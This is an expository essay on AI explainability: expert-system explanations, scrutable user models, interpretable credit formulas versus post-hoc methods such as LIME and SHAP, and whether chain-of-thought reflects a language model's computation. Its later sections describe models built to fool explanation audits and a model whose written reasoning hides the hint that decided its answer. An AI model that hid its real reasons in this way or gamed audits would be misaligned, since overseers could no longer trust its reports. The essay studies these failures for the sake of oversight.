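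Experts often explain their conclusions this way. Clancey's doctors used causal stories to confirm a diagnosis they had reached by a shorter route, and few colleagues would want to hear about every possibility they had considered and dropped. Teachers sometimes simplify to the point of being wrong. Swartout called these simplifications "white lies" and thought a program might use them, though XPLAIN did not. A program could first describe an older version of the Advisor, which reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium was too low, and then explain that the current version used a sliding scale.

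The drawback is that the reader no longer inspects what the program did. In the *Diplococcus* example, most of the program's certainty might have come from a faulty rule about hospital infections. The story about alcohol would still be medically sound, and the doctor would have no reason to look for the faulty rule. She could use the explanation to judge whether the diagnosis was plausible, but not whether the program had a good basis for it. Post-hoc explanations of machine learning models have the same weakness.

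How much the reader loses depends on how closely the explanation is tied to the original reasoning. Wick and Thompson still used the program's line of reasoning, together with other knowledge. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a tool that explained manufacturing plans without relying on a trace of how the planning program had worked. Swartout had already identified a problem with working backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it. More than one set of reasons may fit, and the explainer has to choose between them.

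### Trace, justification and strategy

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, separates explanations of a reasoning process from explanation as a new act of problem solving. For a program's own reasoning, the work after MYCIN distinguished three kinds of content, which L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson later compared in an experiment. If a doctor asks why MYCIN wants to know about alcoholism, there are three correct answers:

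- **Trace:** the program is trying rule 535 and has already established that the patient has bacterial meningitis and is over 17.
- **Justification:** alcoholism can let bacteria from the throat reach the lungs, and it weakens the body's defences.
- **Strategy:** the program has settled the general type of infection and is now looking for risk factors that point to particular bacteria.

Clancey's categories of diseases and findings are not a fourth answer, because both the justification and the strategy use them.

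Each answer helps people find a different kind of error. A trace can show a wrong age or a rule that should not have applied. It would not have exposed the myxedema error, because the early Advisor followed its instructions correctly and the mistake was in the medical reason for them. A statement of strategy can show that the program never considered a possibility or stopped too early.

Justifications are the hardest of the three to check, because they concern medicine as well as the program. Clancey first saw them as objective records of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he believed that people could find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He recommended recording what had been wrong with the previous version, which gives later readers a specific claim to test.

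## User models that people can inspect and correct

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, named scrutability in her research on user models. People inspecting their own user models often know whether the information is right because it is about them, an advantage that doctors using MYCIN lacked. In Kay's view, letting learners see their models would protect them from programs that infer too much from too little information, and would make programmers more accountable. Kay also cites the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which required that people get their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source.

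But a correction is only useful if the system acts on it, and systems differ a good deal in whether they do.

### Storing evidence instead of conclusions

Kay's accretion representation stores the evidence about a user and works out a conclusion when a program needs it. If a teaching program instead stored only its latest conclusion about a student and overwrote it whenever new information arrived, nobody could find out where the conclusion came from. *Generic User Modeling Systems* (Kobsa, 2001) describes Kay's toolkit, um, which kept a list of evidence for and against each statement about a user. Each item had a source, a time stamp and a type, such as an observation, the result of a rule or something the user had entered.

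Personis, a framework built on the same idea, has two basic operations, "tell", which an application uses to add evidence, and "ask", which it uses to request a value. For each request, a filter selects the evidence that the application may use, and a procedure called a resolver turns that evidence into an answer. According to Personis' *Introduction*, applications can choose different resolvers, so the model can hold contradictory evidence without resolving the contradiction in advance.

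Suppose a model contains this evidence about whether a student, Mia, can add fractions:

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Quiz program | Observation | Three wrong answers |
| 9 March | Homework program | Observation | Two right answers |

A resolver that counts answers rates Mia as unable to add fractions, by three to two, while one that uses only the latest evidence rates her as able to. Her teaching program counts answers, so it gives her a remedial lesson. When she asks why, it shows her the evidence and the counting rule, and she remembers that her brother was using her account on 2 March.

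Mia enters a statement that she can add fractions. This adds one item in her favour and makes the result three to three. If the program treats a tie as "not known", she still gets the lesson, even though her correction is now in the model. The program could use a resolver that ranks a student's own statements above observations, but then students could skip any lesson by claiming to know the topic. A better solution is to let Mia exclude the quiz answers, because they are the mistake. The result is then three to zero. If the filter hides the answers without deleting them, her teacher can still find out what the program would have concluded on 5 March and why.

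Kay also suggested letting learners experiment with their models. Mia could temporarily change hers to describe a much more advanced student, see how the teaching changed, and then restore the original model.

### Whether people could find the explanation in Tutor3

The example assumes that Mia found her evidence easily. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2003) tested whether people could do something similar in Tutor3, a teaching website. Its user model consisted of a student's answers to eight questions, such as what her goals were and whether historical background interested her. Lesson writers could attach a condition to any passage, for example that only students who were revising should see it.

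A link at the bottom of each adapted page, labelled "How was this page adapted to you?", opened a list of the answers that had affected the page. From there, students could open a copy of the page with the included passages in green and the excluded ones in red.

There was already reason to doubt that students would use this. In a field trial of the first version of Tutor, 113 students registered and 29% explored the adaptation. Only 27% of those, or about nine students, checked what the program had included and left out. A test of the second version showed that users could not understand the adaptation, so Czarkowski and Kay redesigned the explanations.

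Five people tested Tutor3 while thinking aloud. Each played Fred, an invented student starting a course on the UNIX operating system. They filled in his profile, worked out whether one answer had affected a page, predicted how a sentence would read if he changed that answer, and then changed the answer.

| Participant | Found the explanation | Understood it | Changed the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adult | With help | Partly | No |
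| Second adult | With help | Yes | Yes |
| First computing student | With help, late in the test | Eventually | Yes |
| Second computing student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secondary school pupil | A browser fault opened it | Yes | Yes |

The main difficulty was finding the controls. Only one person found the link without help or luck. The adult who failed to change the page could not work out how to get back to the profile, which opened from an icon of a head. The second computing student filled in the profile page, which stated that students could change their answers at any time, but still believed that they had no control over the adaptation.

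Before finding the link, the first computing student changed an answer, returned to the lesson and looked for differences. The student found a passage that the program had added, but not what it had left out.

Five people are too few to estimate how many students would have trouble with Tutor3, and the worksheet told these five to look for adaptations, which ordinary students might not think to do. Once people reached the controls, their edits worked. The pages followed simple conditions, so a new answer changed the text exactly as the explanation indicated. This was easier because Tutor3 inferred nothing about its students, so the only errors they could correct were in their own answers.

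### Rules learned in an office

Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, built a system at Lancaster University that inferred things about its users. It recorded the temperature, humidity, noise and light in an office, whether the window was open, and when the occupant switched on a fan or heater. It learned if-then rules from these records and used them to operate the devices or to suggest doing so.

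Cheverst and colleagues chose a learning method that produced readable rules. They used fuzzy categories, which allow a temperature to be partly "hot" and partly "mild". In their example, the system learns from ten short records that the fan should be on when the office is hot. At 26°C, the office counts as 0.75 hot and 0.25 mild. Adding up the rules gives 0.76 for switching the fan on and 0.05 for switching it off, so the system switches the fan on.

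The occupant could ask for the rule behind an action and the records behind the rule. She could add rules of her own, move the boundary between "mild" and "hot", or tell the system not to use a rule again. The example gives only 0.01 for switching the fan on without the rule about hot offices, so blocking that rule would have the effect she wanted.

Four of the developers used the system in their offices for about a month, while they were still modifying it. They learned that people would not put up with much extra work. An early version required users to report every time they switched on the fan, which they found too much effort. They also disliked a box that interrupted their work to make suggestions. One user wanted the heater to come on automatically but the fan to come on only after a warning, because the fan might blow papers around. Another preferred the opposite.

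The researchers then gave a questionnaire to 30 people, 26 of whom had only seen descriptions and screenshots. More than 90% wanted control over such a system. How clear they found the rules depended on the format. Sentences such as "I turned on the fan because the temperature is hot" were clear to 69%, and a decision tree was clear to 59%. Only 10% found a table of if-then rules clear, although the system displayed its rules in a similar table.

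The study collected people's opinions about inspecting rules. Participants did not have to find and repair a wrong rule, so the study is weaker evidence than the Tutor3 test of what ordinary users can do.

### When the user model became a list of numbers

Kobsa noted in 2001 that commercial systems often used a customer's behaviour to change what she saw without recording the interest or knowledge behind that behaviour. Neural networks made this problem harder to solve. A company can show people their entries in a model made of rules or separate skills, but Pardos and colleagues point out that a neural network usually has no explicit entries to show.

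A course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, learned from 2.2 million course enrolments by about 108,000 students. It represented each course as a vector, a list of numbers, and placed courses close together if students took them in similar contexts. A second network turned a student's history into another list of numbers and predicted her next courses. No single number in these lists stands for something like an interest in chemistry.

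When 20 students tried an early version, some wanted to know why it suggested particular courses. Pardos and colleagues responded by training the second network to predict both a student's courses and the words in their descriptions. The five most likely words then served as a rough description of the student. Adding words did not make the course predictions less accurate, but not all the words were informative. A first-year chemistry student got "radioactive" and "kinetics", but also "equivalent" and "emphasis".

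The words describe the same internal state that produces the recommendations, so the two are somewhat related. But a student can't delete "kinetics" and get different courses, because the word is an output of the network. In terms of the Mia example, the student sees a summary of the conclusion without the evidence or any way to change it.

Pardos and colleagues gave students a separate control, with which they could name a subject they liked and one they disliked. The system scores each course by

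score = distance from the disliked subject − distance from the liked subject

A request for economics courses close to public policy and far from statistics returned courses on American economic history and global inequality at the top. Swapping the two subjects brought up mathematical economics and econometrics. These results fit the requests well, but a student who uses this control only adds a preference to the calculation and does not correct what the network has learned about her.

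### Profiles written in ordinary language

Language models offered another way to make the user model readable. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the numbers with a short written summary of a person's preferences. The system would have to personalise its recommendations using only this text. Otherwise, a company could display an accurate summary while its recommender continued to use hidden numbers.

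Typically, one language model writes a profile from a person's reviews or viewing history, and a second model uses it to rank films or products. In the examples from *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a user could delete a dislike that the system had wrongly inferred or add an interest in horror films.

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, simulated such edits. They selected 200 users whose profiles did not mention a particular feature and had a language model add a liking for it. Every feature they tested then became more common in the top ten recommendations. They tested only additions, which may be the easier kind of edit.

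Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, also tested requests to see less of something. They used 19 film genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", with ten users for each. In every test, the system ranked 50 films with the feature and 50 without it, before and after an edit to the profile. This gives 2,500 pairs of one film with the feature and one without. The score is the share of pairs in which the film with the feature ranks higher, so a random order scores about 0.5.

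Requests for more of a feature moved the ranking in the right direction for 89 of the 94 features, and requests for less did so for 76. The changes were small. On average, asking for more raised the score by 0.048, or about 119 of the 2,500 pairs, and asking for less lowered it by 0.027, or about 67 pairs. For "the dog dies", the reduction was 0.0011, or about three pairs, so a user who wrote that she did not want to see such films would notice practically no difference.

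Much of the problem was that the language model lacked information about which films the warnings applied to. When Zhou and colleagues added this information to the film descriptions, the effect of asking for less became ten times as large for content warnings. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so newer models with more information about films may do better.

The ranking method could also make an edit have the opposite of its intended effect. Some recommenders convert the profile and the film descriptions into vectors and recommend the films closest to the profile. With this method, asking for less of something increased it by 0.047 on average. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, brings the profile closer to films about it. The user would then get more of what she wanted less of, even though her profile stated her preference correctly.

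An edit should also leave the person's other preferences unchanged. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested this on profiles for the clothing retailer H&M by adding or removing a colour or a type of garment. Two language models, used as judges, rated the rest of the profile as unchanged in at least 98% of cases. This result covers only the profile text, so it does not show that unrelated recommendations stayed the same.

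### Editing interests on Instagram

These tests used simulated edits, but Meta has put editable interests into a working product. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers interests from people's activity and lists some of them in plain words. It displays an inferred interest only if enough of the person's activity supports it. Users can add interests or suppress them, and the system stores these choices separately from its own inferences and gives them priority.

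When 393 users reviewed the interests that a system displayed for them, they judged about 88.5% to be accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested in them, and 29% were passing interests. In these cases the system drew the wrong conclusion from real evidence, so users could correct errors that a check of the records would have missed.

Adding an interest usually had an effect. Among people who watched more than ten videos after making the change, an average of 79.6% of a user's new interests were followed by a matching video later the same day. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so a randomised experiment with a slightly narrower measure gives better evidence of what the edits achieved. In that experiment, switching off all the parts of the system that respond to additions reduced same-day matches by 33.5 percentage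 points.

Guo and colleagues tested a stronger filter for suppressed interests, which also demoted similar content. It made these interests 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day than the existing filter did. This reduction is relative, so it does not show how often they reappeared, but some clearly did.

The list also only partly determines the recommendations. Guo and colleagues do not claim to reveal the system's whole internal state, and the ordinary recommender continues to learn from behaviour. A user can correct every interest on her list and still get a video for reasons not on it, so CLEAR does not meet the condition that Radlinski and colleagues set.

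## Following a model's own calculation or reading an explanation of it

The list of interests on Instagram describes the recommender without showing its calculation. A bank could use an interpretable model and let a refused applicant follow the calculation that decided her case, or it could use an opaque model and give her a post-hoc explanation.

### A score that the applicant can recalculate

Suppose the bank uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 40:

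score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

The applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for three years. Her score is

20 + 20 − 15 + 6 = 31

so the bank refuses her.

With the formula and a copy of her inputs, she can check the refusal without anyone's help. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger, she can remove it, get a score of 46 and show the bank that its own formula requires an approval. If the inputs are right, she knows she is nine points short. She would be approved with an income of €58,000, with seven and a half years in the job, or with an income of €50,000 and five years in the job.

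She can also object to the formula itself, in which one missed payment cancels out €30,000 of income. Someone who earns €100,000, started work yesterday and has missed two payments gets exactly 40 points and a loan. She can work out this result before any such person applies, and she may think it unfair. An auditor could recalculate a year of old decisions to check whether the bank used the formula.

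Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose a test for this kind of model, which the loan formula easily meets. A person should be able to predict how changing one input would change the output, and to adjust that response reliably.

The formula does not show why a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points rather than 5, or whether the old loans used to set that number were well chosen. The weights can also be misleading. John (2025) warns in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that different versions of such a model can produce the same predictions. If the bank also recorded job length in months, it could replace the 2 points per year with 1 point per year and a twelfth of a point per month. Every score would stay the same, but job length would look half as important to someone who read only the term for years.

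### More terms, and terms that depend on each other

The formula is easy to follow because each term stands alone. Suppose the bank adds one more:

+ 1 × missed payments × years in current job

The applicant's score rises to 34. The missed payment now takes 12 points off her score, but it would take only 5 off the score of someone with ten years in a job. The effect of a missed payment now depends on how long the applicant has been in the job.

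Generalised additive models go further by replacing each weight with a curve. Some versions also include a surface for certain pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f with one subscript is the curve for one input, and f₁₂ is the surface for the first two inputs together. The pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death was of this type, with 56 curves and surfaces. Weld and Bansal describe its curve for age, on which the risk stays low up to about 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. They suspect that the jump and the drop reflect how aggressively doctors treat very old patients.

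Once doctors had spotted the asthma pattern, they could remove it by setting the model's single asthma component to zero. The developers could also add an input for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retrain the model. Neither repair requires guessing where in the model the pattern is.

But 56 graphs are a lot to examine, and a model with 30 inputs could have 30 curves and 435 surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what is known about the field. Koike's alternative forces every surface into the shape of a simple hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with irregular surfaces. An analyst still has to decide how many surfaces a person can be expected to check.

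A decision made by a long model can sometimes be explained by a short reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list. Even if the list has hundreds of entries, a single one that applies to the applicant is a complete reason for refusing her. That reason is less useful for planning, because she may meet several conditions, and then fixing the one in her refusal letter would not get her the loan.

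### A surrogate that agrees 80 times out of 100

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. Unknown to the staff, it refuses applicants only if they have missed a payment and have been in their job for under five years. The bank cannot read this rule from the weights, so it builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's answers. The surrogate refuses everyone with a missed payment. The bank compares the two on 100 similar applicants:

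| Applicants | Number | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 50 | Approves | Approves |
| Missed payment, under five years in job | 30 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Missed payment, five years or more in job | 20 | Approves | Refuses |

The model and the surrogate agree on 80 of the 100 applicants. The applicant with one missed payment and three years in her job is among the 30 whom both refuse. The surrogate correctly predicts her refusal, but its reason leaves out her time in the job. This omission matters because she cannot undo a missed payment, but she could stay in her job for two more years and apply again.

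People who ask for a reason are unlikely to notice the problem. All 30 people the network refuses have missed a payment, so the surrogate's reason fits them all. The surrogate disagrees with the network about 20 people, all of whom got their loans and so have little cause to ask why. An auditor who tested the surrogate only on refusals would measure 100% agreement.

A surrogate can even match every answer while using the wrong inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are linked with race in the data, so a model that used race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS never used race.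 This argument concerns what COMPAS calculates and does not settle whether its scores are fair.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

A surrogate for the whole network has to fit everyone. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds one for a single decision. It creates many altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble her. It chooses the simple model g that minimises

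Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

In this formula, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's output, g(z) is the simple model's output, π(z) is the weight for closeness to the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

In the loan example, only two facts matter, so there are four possible copies. The network refuses only the copy with both a missed payment and a short time in the job. If all four copies have equal weight, the best-fitting linear model gives each of these facts a coefficient of 0.5, so LIME identifies the reason missing from the surrogate.

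Shapley values divide the credit for a result among the inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s for sharing the gains of a group among its members, and a popular program called SHAP applies them to machine learning. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, such as someone with no missed payments and ten years in a job, and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change it causes, averaged over every possible order:

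φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is a set of inputs that have already been switched. The value v(S) is the model's output with only those inputs switched, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

If the missed payment is added first, the network still approves, and it refuses only once the job is added. In the opposite order, the missed payment triggers the refusal. Each input therefore gets 0.5.

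The result depends on the reference applicant. If that person has also been in a job for three years but has never missed a payment, the calculation attributes the whole difference between the two applicants' results to the missed payment and none to the job. With many inputs, the calculation also becomes too large to do in full, since 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. SHAP and similar programs normally use shortcuts or estimates.

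Shapley values add little to the interpretable formula. The applicant scores 24 points lower than a reference applicant who earns €50,000, has missed no payments and has been in a job for five years. Her income accounts for 5 of those points, the missed payment for 15 and her time in her job for 4, as anyone could find by subtraction.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for an altered applicant x′ whom the network would approve and who is as close as possible to the real applicant x:

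minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

The distance d has to compare unlike things, such as two years in a job and one missed payment. Rudin objects that the best change is the one easiest for the applicant, and that the bank does not know which change that is. One person may find it easier to save money, another to get a better-paid job, and either change may turn out harder than the applicant expected.

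A second bank shows why the choice of method matters. This bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has been in a job for under five years, so either fact is enough. LIME, again with equal weights for the four copies, and Shapley values, with the original reference applicant, give these results:

| | Refuses if both facts are true | Refuses if either fact is true |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
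| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest change that brings approval | Change either one | Change both |

An applicant who received only the weights could not tell the banks apart, although waiting two years would get her a loan from the first and make no difference at the second. LIME can distinguish the banks if it counts closer copies more heavily. If each changed fact makes a copy count a quarter as much, the weights become 0.8 and 0.8 for the first bank and 0.2 and 0.2 for the second. The weights then depend partly on how the analyst defines closeness.

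In the forms described here, all three methods change the inputs and record the output. They can show which of the applicant's details affected the answer, but not the steps inside the network or the past loans it was trained on.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. This resembles the necessity test in recommender systems. The surrogate's reason passes the deletion test because the network approves the applicant once the missed payment is removed. To discover that the reason is incomplete, researchers must also delete inputs that the explanation leaves out, or keep only the inputs it includes.

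Researchers usually delete a number by replacing it with another. If they replace the applicant's three years with the average for all applicants, the result depends on that average. If it is six, the network approves her and her job seems to matter. If it is four, the network still refuses her and her job seems irrelevant.

Images have a similar problem, since a photo with missing pixels may confuse a network simply because it looks strange. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network on the altered photos. They found that several popular methods were no better than random choice at finding important pixels. But retraining produces a new network, so they were no longer testing the one that made the decision.

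Another test replaces some or all of a network's trained weights with random numbers. If an explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on the trained values. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 on heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered. Some methods then produced very different maps, while others produced maps that hardly changed and looked like simple outlines of the objects. In a related example from Rudin, the heat map for why a photo shows a husky looks much like the one for why the same photo shows a flute. Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change with the network and still be wrong.

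Researchers can also build a model that decides for a known reason and check whether an explanation method finds that reason. The loan network is an imaginary example, since its rule is known from the start. A real example is the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow. LIME's developers deliberately trained it on photos in which only the wolves stood in snow, and LIME highlighted the snow.

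A dishonest developer can defeat explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial copies of real records. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that based decisions on race for real people's records but used a harmless input for the artificial copies. The explanations often named that input instead of race. A bank could do the same, so an auditor should test explanations on real applications as well as invented ones.

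Success with a planted reason is also limited evidence about ordinary models, whose reasons may involve many inputs at once. Zhong recommends recording the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. For the loan, the record would include the reference applicant, the definition of closeness and the values that replaced deleted inputs, all of which are needed to repeat the calculation.

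### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she first argues that an explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell when. This objection is again weaker against a counterfactual claim about one applicant, because the bank can test the claim.

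Rudin's practical objections do not depend on this step. People often have to combine a score with information that is not in the data. A loan officer may know that an applicant missed her payment because of a bank error. With the interpretable formula, he can add back the 15 points she lost, but with an opaque model he has to guess how much the missed payment lowered her score. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

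Complicated models also invite mistakes in the inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

With the loan formula's three inputs, it would be about 0.03. An explanation of an opaque model does not remove this problem, and it gives the staff a second model to troubleshoot.

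All this would matter less if interpretable models made many more wrong predictions. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. One of the examples is a model for predicting arrest within two years, which fits into three rules:

1. Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
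2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that courts did not need a secret score with 130 factors, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning in general because, as Rudin says, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it might be interpretable if its owner published it.

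In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and that an additive model by Rudin and colleagues won a prize.

A computer found the three rules for predicting arrests by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

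The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer is willing to give up for a shorter model. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule prevents at least one mistake in every hundred cases. Finding the best list can take a great deal of computation, although a well-designed program solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Rudin also offers a hypothesis about why accurate interpretable models might be common. It concerns what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error on a dataset is within a small margin of the lowest error any known model achieves. Neural networks, groups of decision trees and other methods often do about equally well on the same data while making different predictions, which suggests that the set can be large and varied. A large, varied set probably includes a simple model, but the hypothesis does not help a bank find it.

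Images are harder, since no one can write a sensible rule about single pixels. Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of its training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. A person can see which two heads the network matched but not why it rated them as similar, because the way it measures similarity is also learned.

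### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The older evidence mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

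Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected results from 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, but this advantage shrank over the years. The review provides little evidence about today's strongest models, since it covers papers up to November 2024 and counts a network as large if it has 150 parameters.

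Averages can hide big differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On one dataset they scored 0.701 and 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the formula did almost as well. On another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 there, so most of the gap came from choosing an unsuitable type of interpretable model. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worst where the result depends on many inputs acting together.

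It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable models on 216 datasets. Their ranking was fairly stable for predicting a quantity, but not for sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid and defaulted loans. Models designed to be especially short took much longer to train.

The newest results are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of methods on 51 datasets. For each method, it reports how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. A gap of 20% means that if an interpretable model has an error of 0.10, the best method has 0.08. After tuning, the gap was 30.6% for linear models, 14.4% for explainable boosting machines (a type of additive model) and 6.4% for the top-ranked method.

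By October 2026 the gap had widened because competing methods had improved, while the additive model had not become worse. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked 99 methods on the same benchmark. The explainable boosting machine with default settings was 22.15% behind the best method, up from 16.0% in 2025. The top-ranked method was 4.39% behind.

Many of these competitors are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a large number of artificial tables. To score an applicant, such a model processes her details together with the bank's old loans, which it was not trained on. Because the old loans are inputs to every decision, an inspector has far more to follow than three numbers and a formula.

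This progress weakens the Rashomon argument. When the lowest known error falls, the limit E + ε falls with it, and a simple model that used to be in the set may no longer qualify. Rudin could still answer that benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they do not measure gains from correcting it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods were within 1% of each other on the same data. The bigger gains came when the researchers understood the results well enough to correct the data and try again. However, people can also correct data while using an opaque model.

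Other replies concern what people gain from interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a study of public policy decisions in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than opaque ones. Weld and Bansal accept that some tasks need an inscrutable model, and suggest explanations that users can question in increasing detail. This would help the loan applicant if she thought to ask about her job, but each answer would still be a post-hoc explanation that someone had to test.

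Rudin considers two rules for lawmakers. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. The weaker rule suits the evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between datasets that a bank can measure it only by trying several on its own loans. If the best of them led to three more defaults per thousand loans than the opaque model, the bank and its regulator could discuss whether to accept those defaults in exchange for a formula that applicants can check.

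## Inspecting how language models reach an answer

A bank can use a short formula instead of a neural network, but nobody has one that can summarise a contract or answer a medical question. People can investigate how a language model reached an answer by reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand or by examining the computation inside it.

The reasoning a language model writes out is easy to read but may not match the computation that produced its answer. That computation is unreadable in its raw form, and Sheh and Monteath (2018) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that even a full printout would be useless for all but the simplest problems.

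### Why written reasoning is not a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by processing the question and everything it has written so far. Models often solve hard problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. These steps look like a reasoning trace of the kind MYCIN produced by recording each rule as it applied it. But a language model generates its reasoning in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that the steps it writes are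 the ones that produced the answer.

Even after writing out its reasoning, a model can still draw on the question directly when it writes its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. The written steps may be enough to reach the answer even though the model did not use them.

Sometimes a reader can see from the text that a model's written steps don't lead to its answer. When finding a triangle's perimeter, for example, a model might calculate the third side as 16 cm, then add 13 cm instead in the next step without mentioning the change. The written steps would give 33 cm, but the model correctly answers 30 cm, so some of the work that produced the answer is missing from the text.

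Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating written reasoning as a faithful explanation:

- each step makes a difference to the conclusion;
- the conclusion depends on the reasoning;
- the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the answer;
- the steps are sound, for example logically correct.

The last condition, soundness, fits less well than the others because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain the same mistakes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and do not strictly require soundness.

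They also examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed. The share was higher among medical papers (14 of 35). A language model sorted the papers, so these figures are estimates.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint that favours another option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

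Suppose a loan officer at a bank asks a language model to assess an application and adds that his manager expects a refusal. The model recommends a refusal and writes two paragraphs about the applicant's debts. If the model would have recommended approval without the remark about the manager, its explanation leaves out the factor that decided the recommendation.

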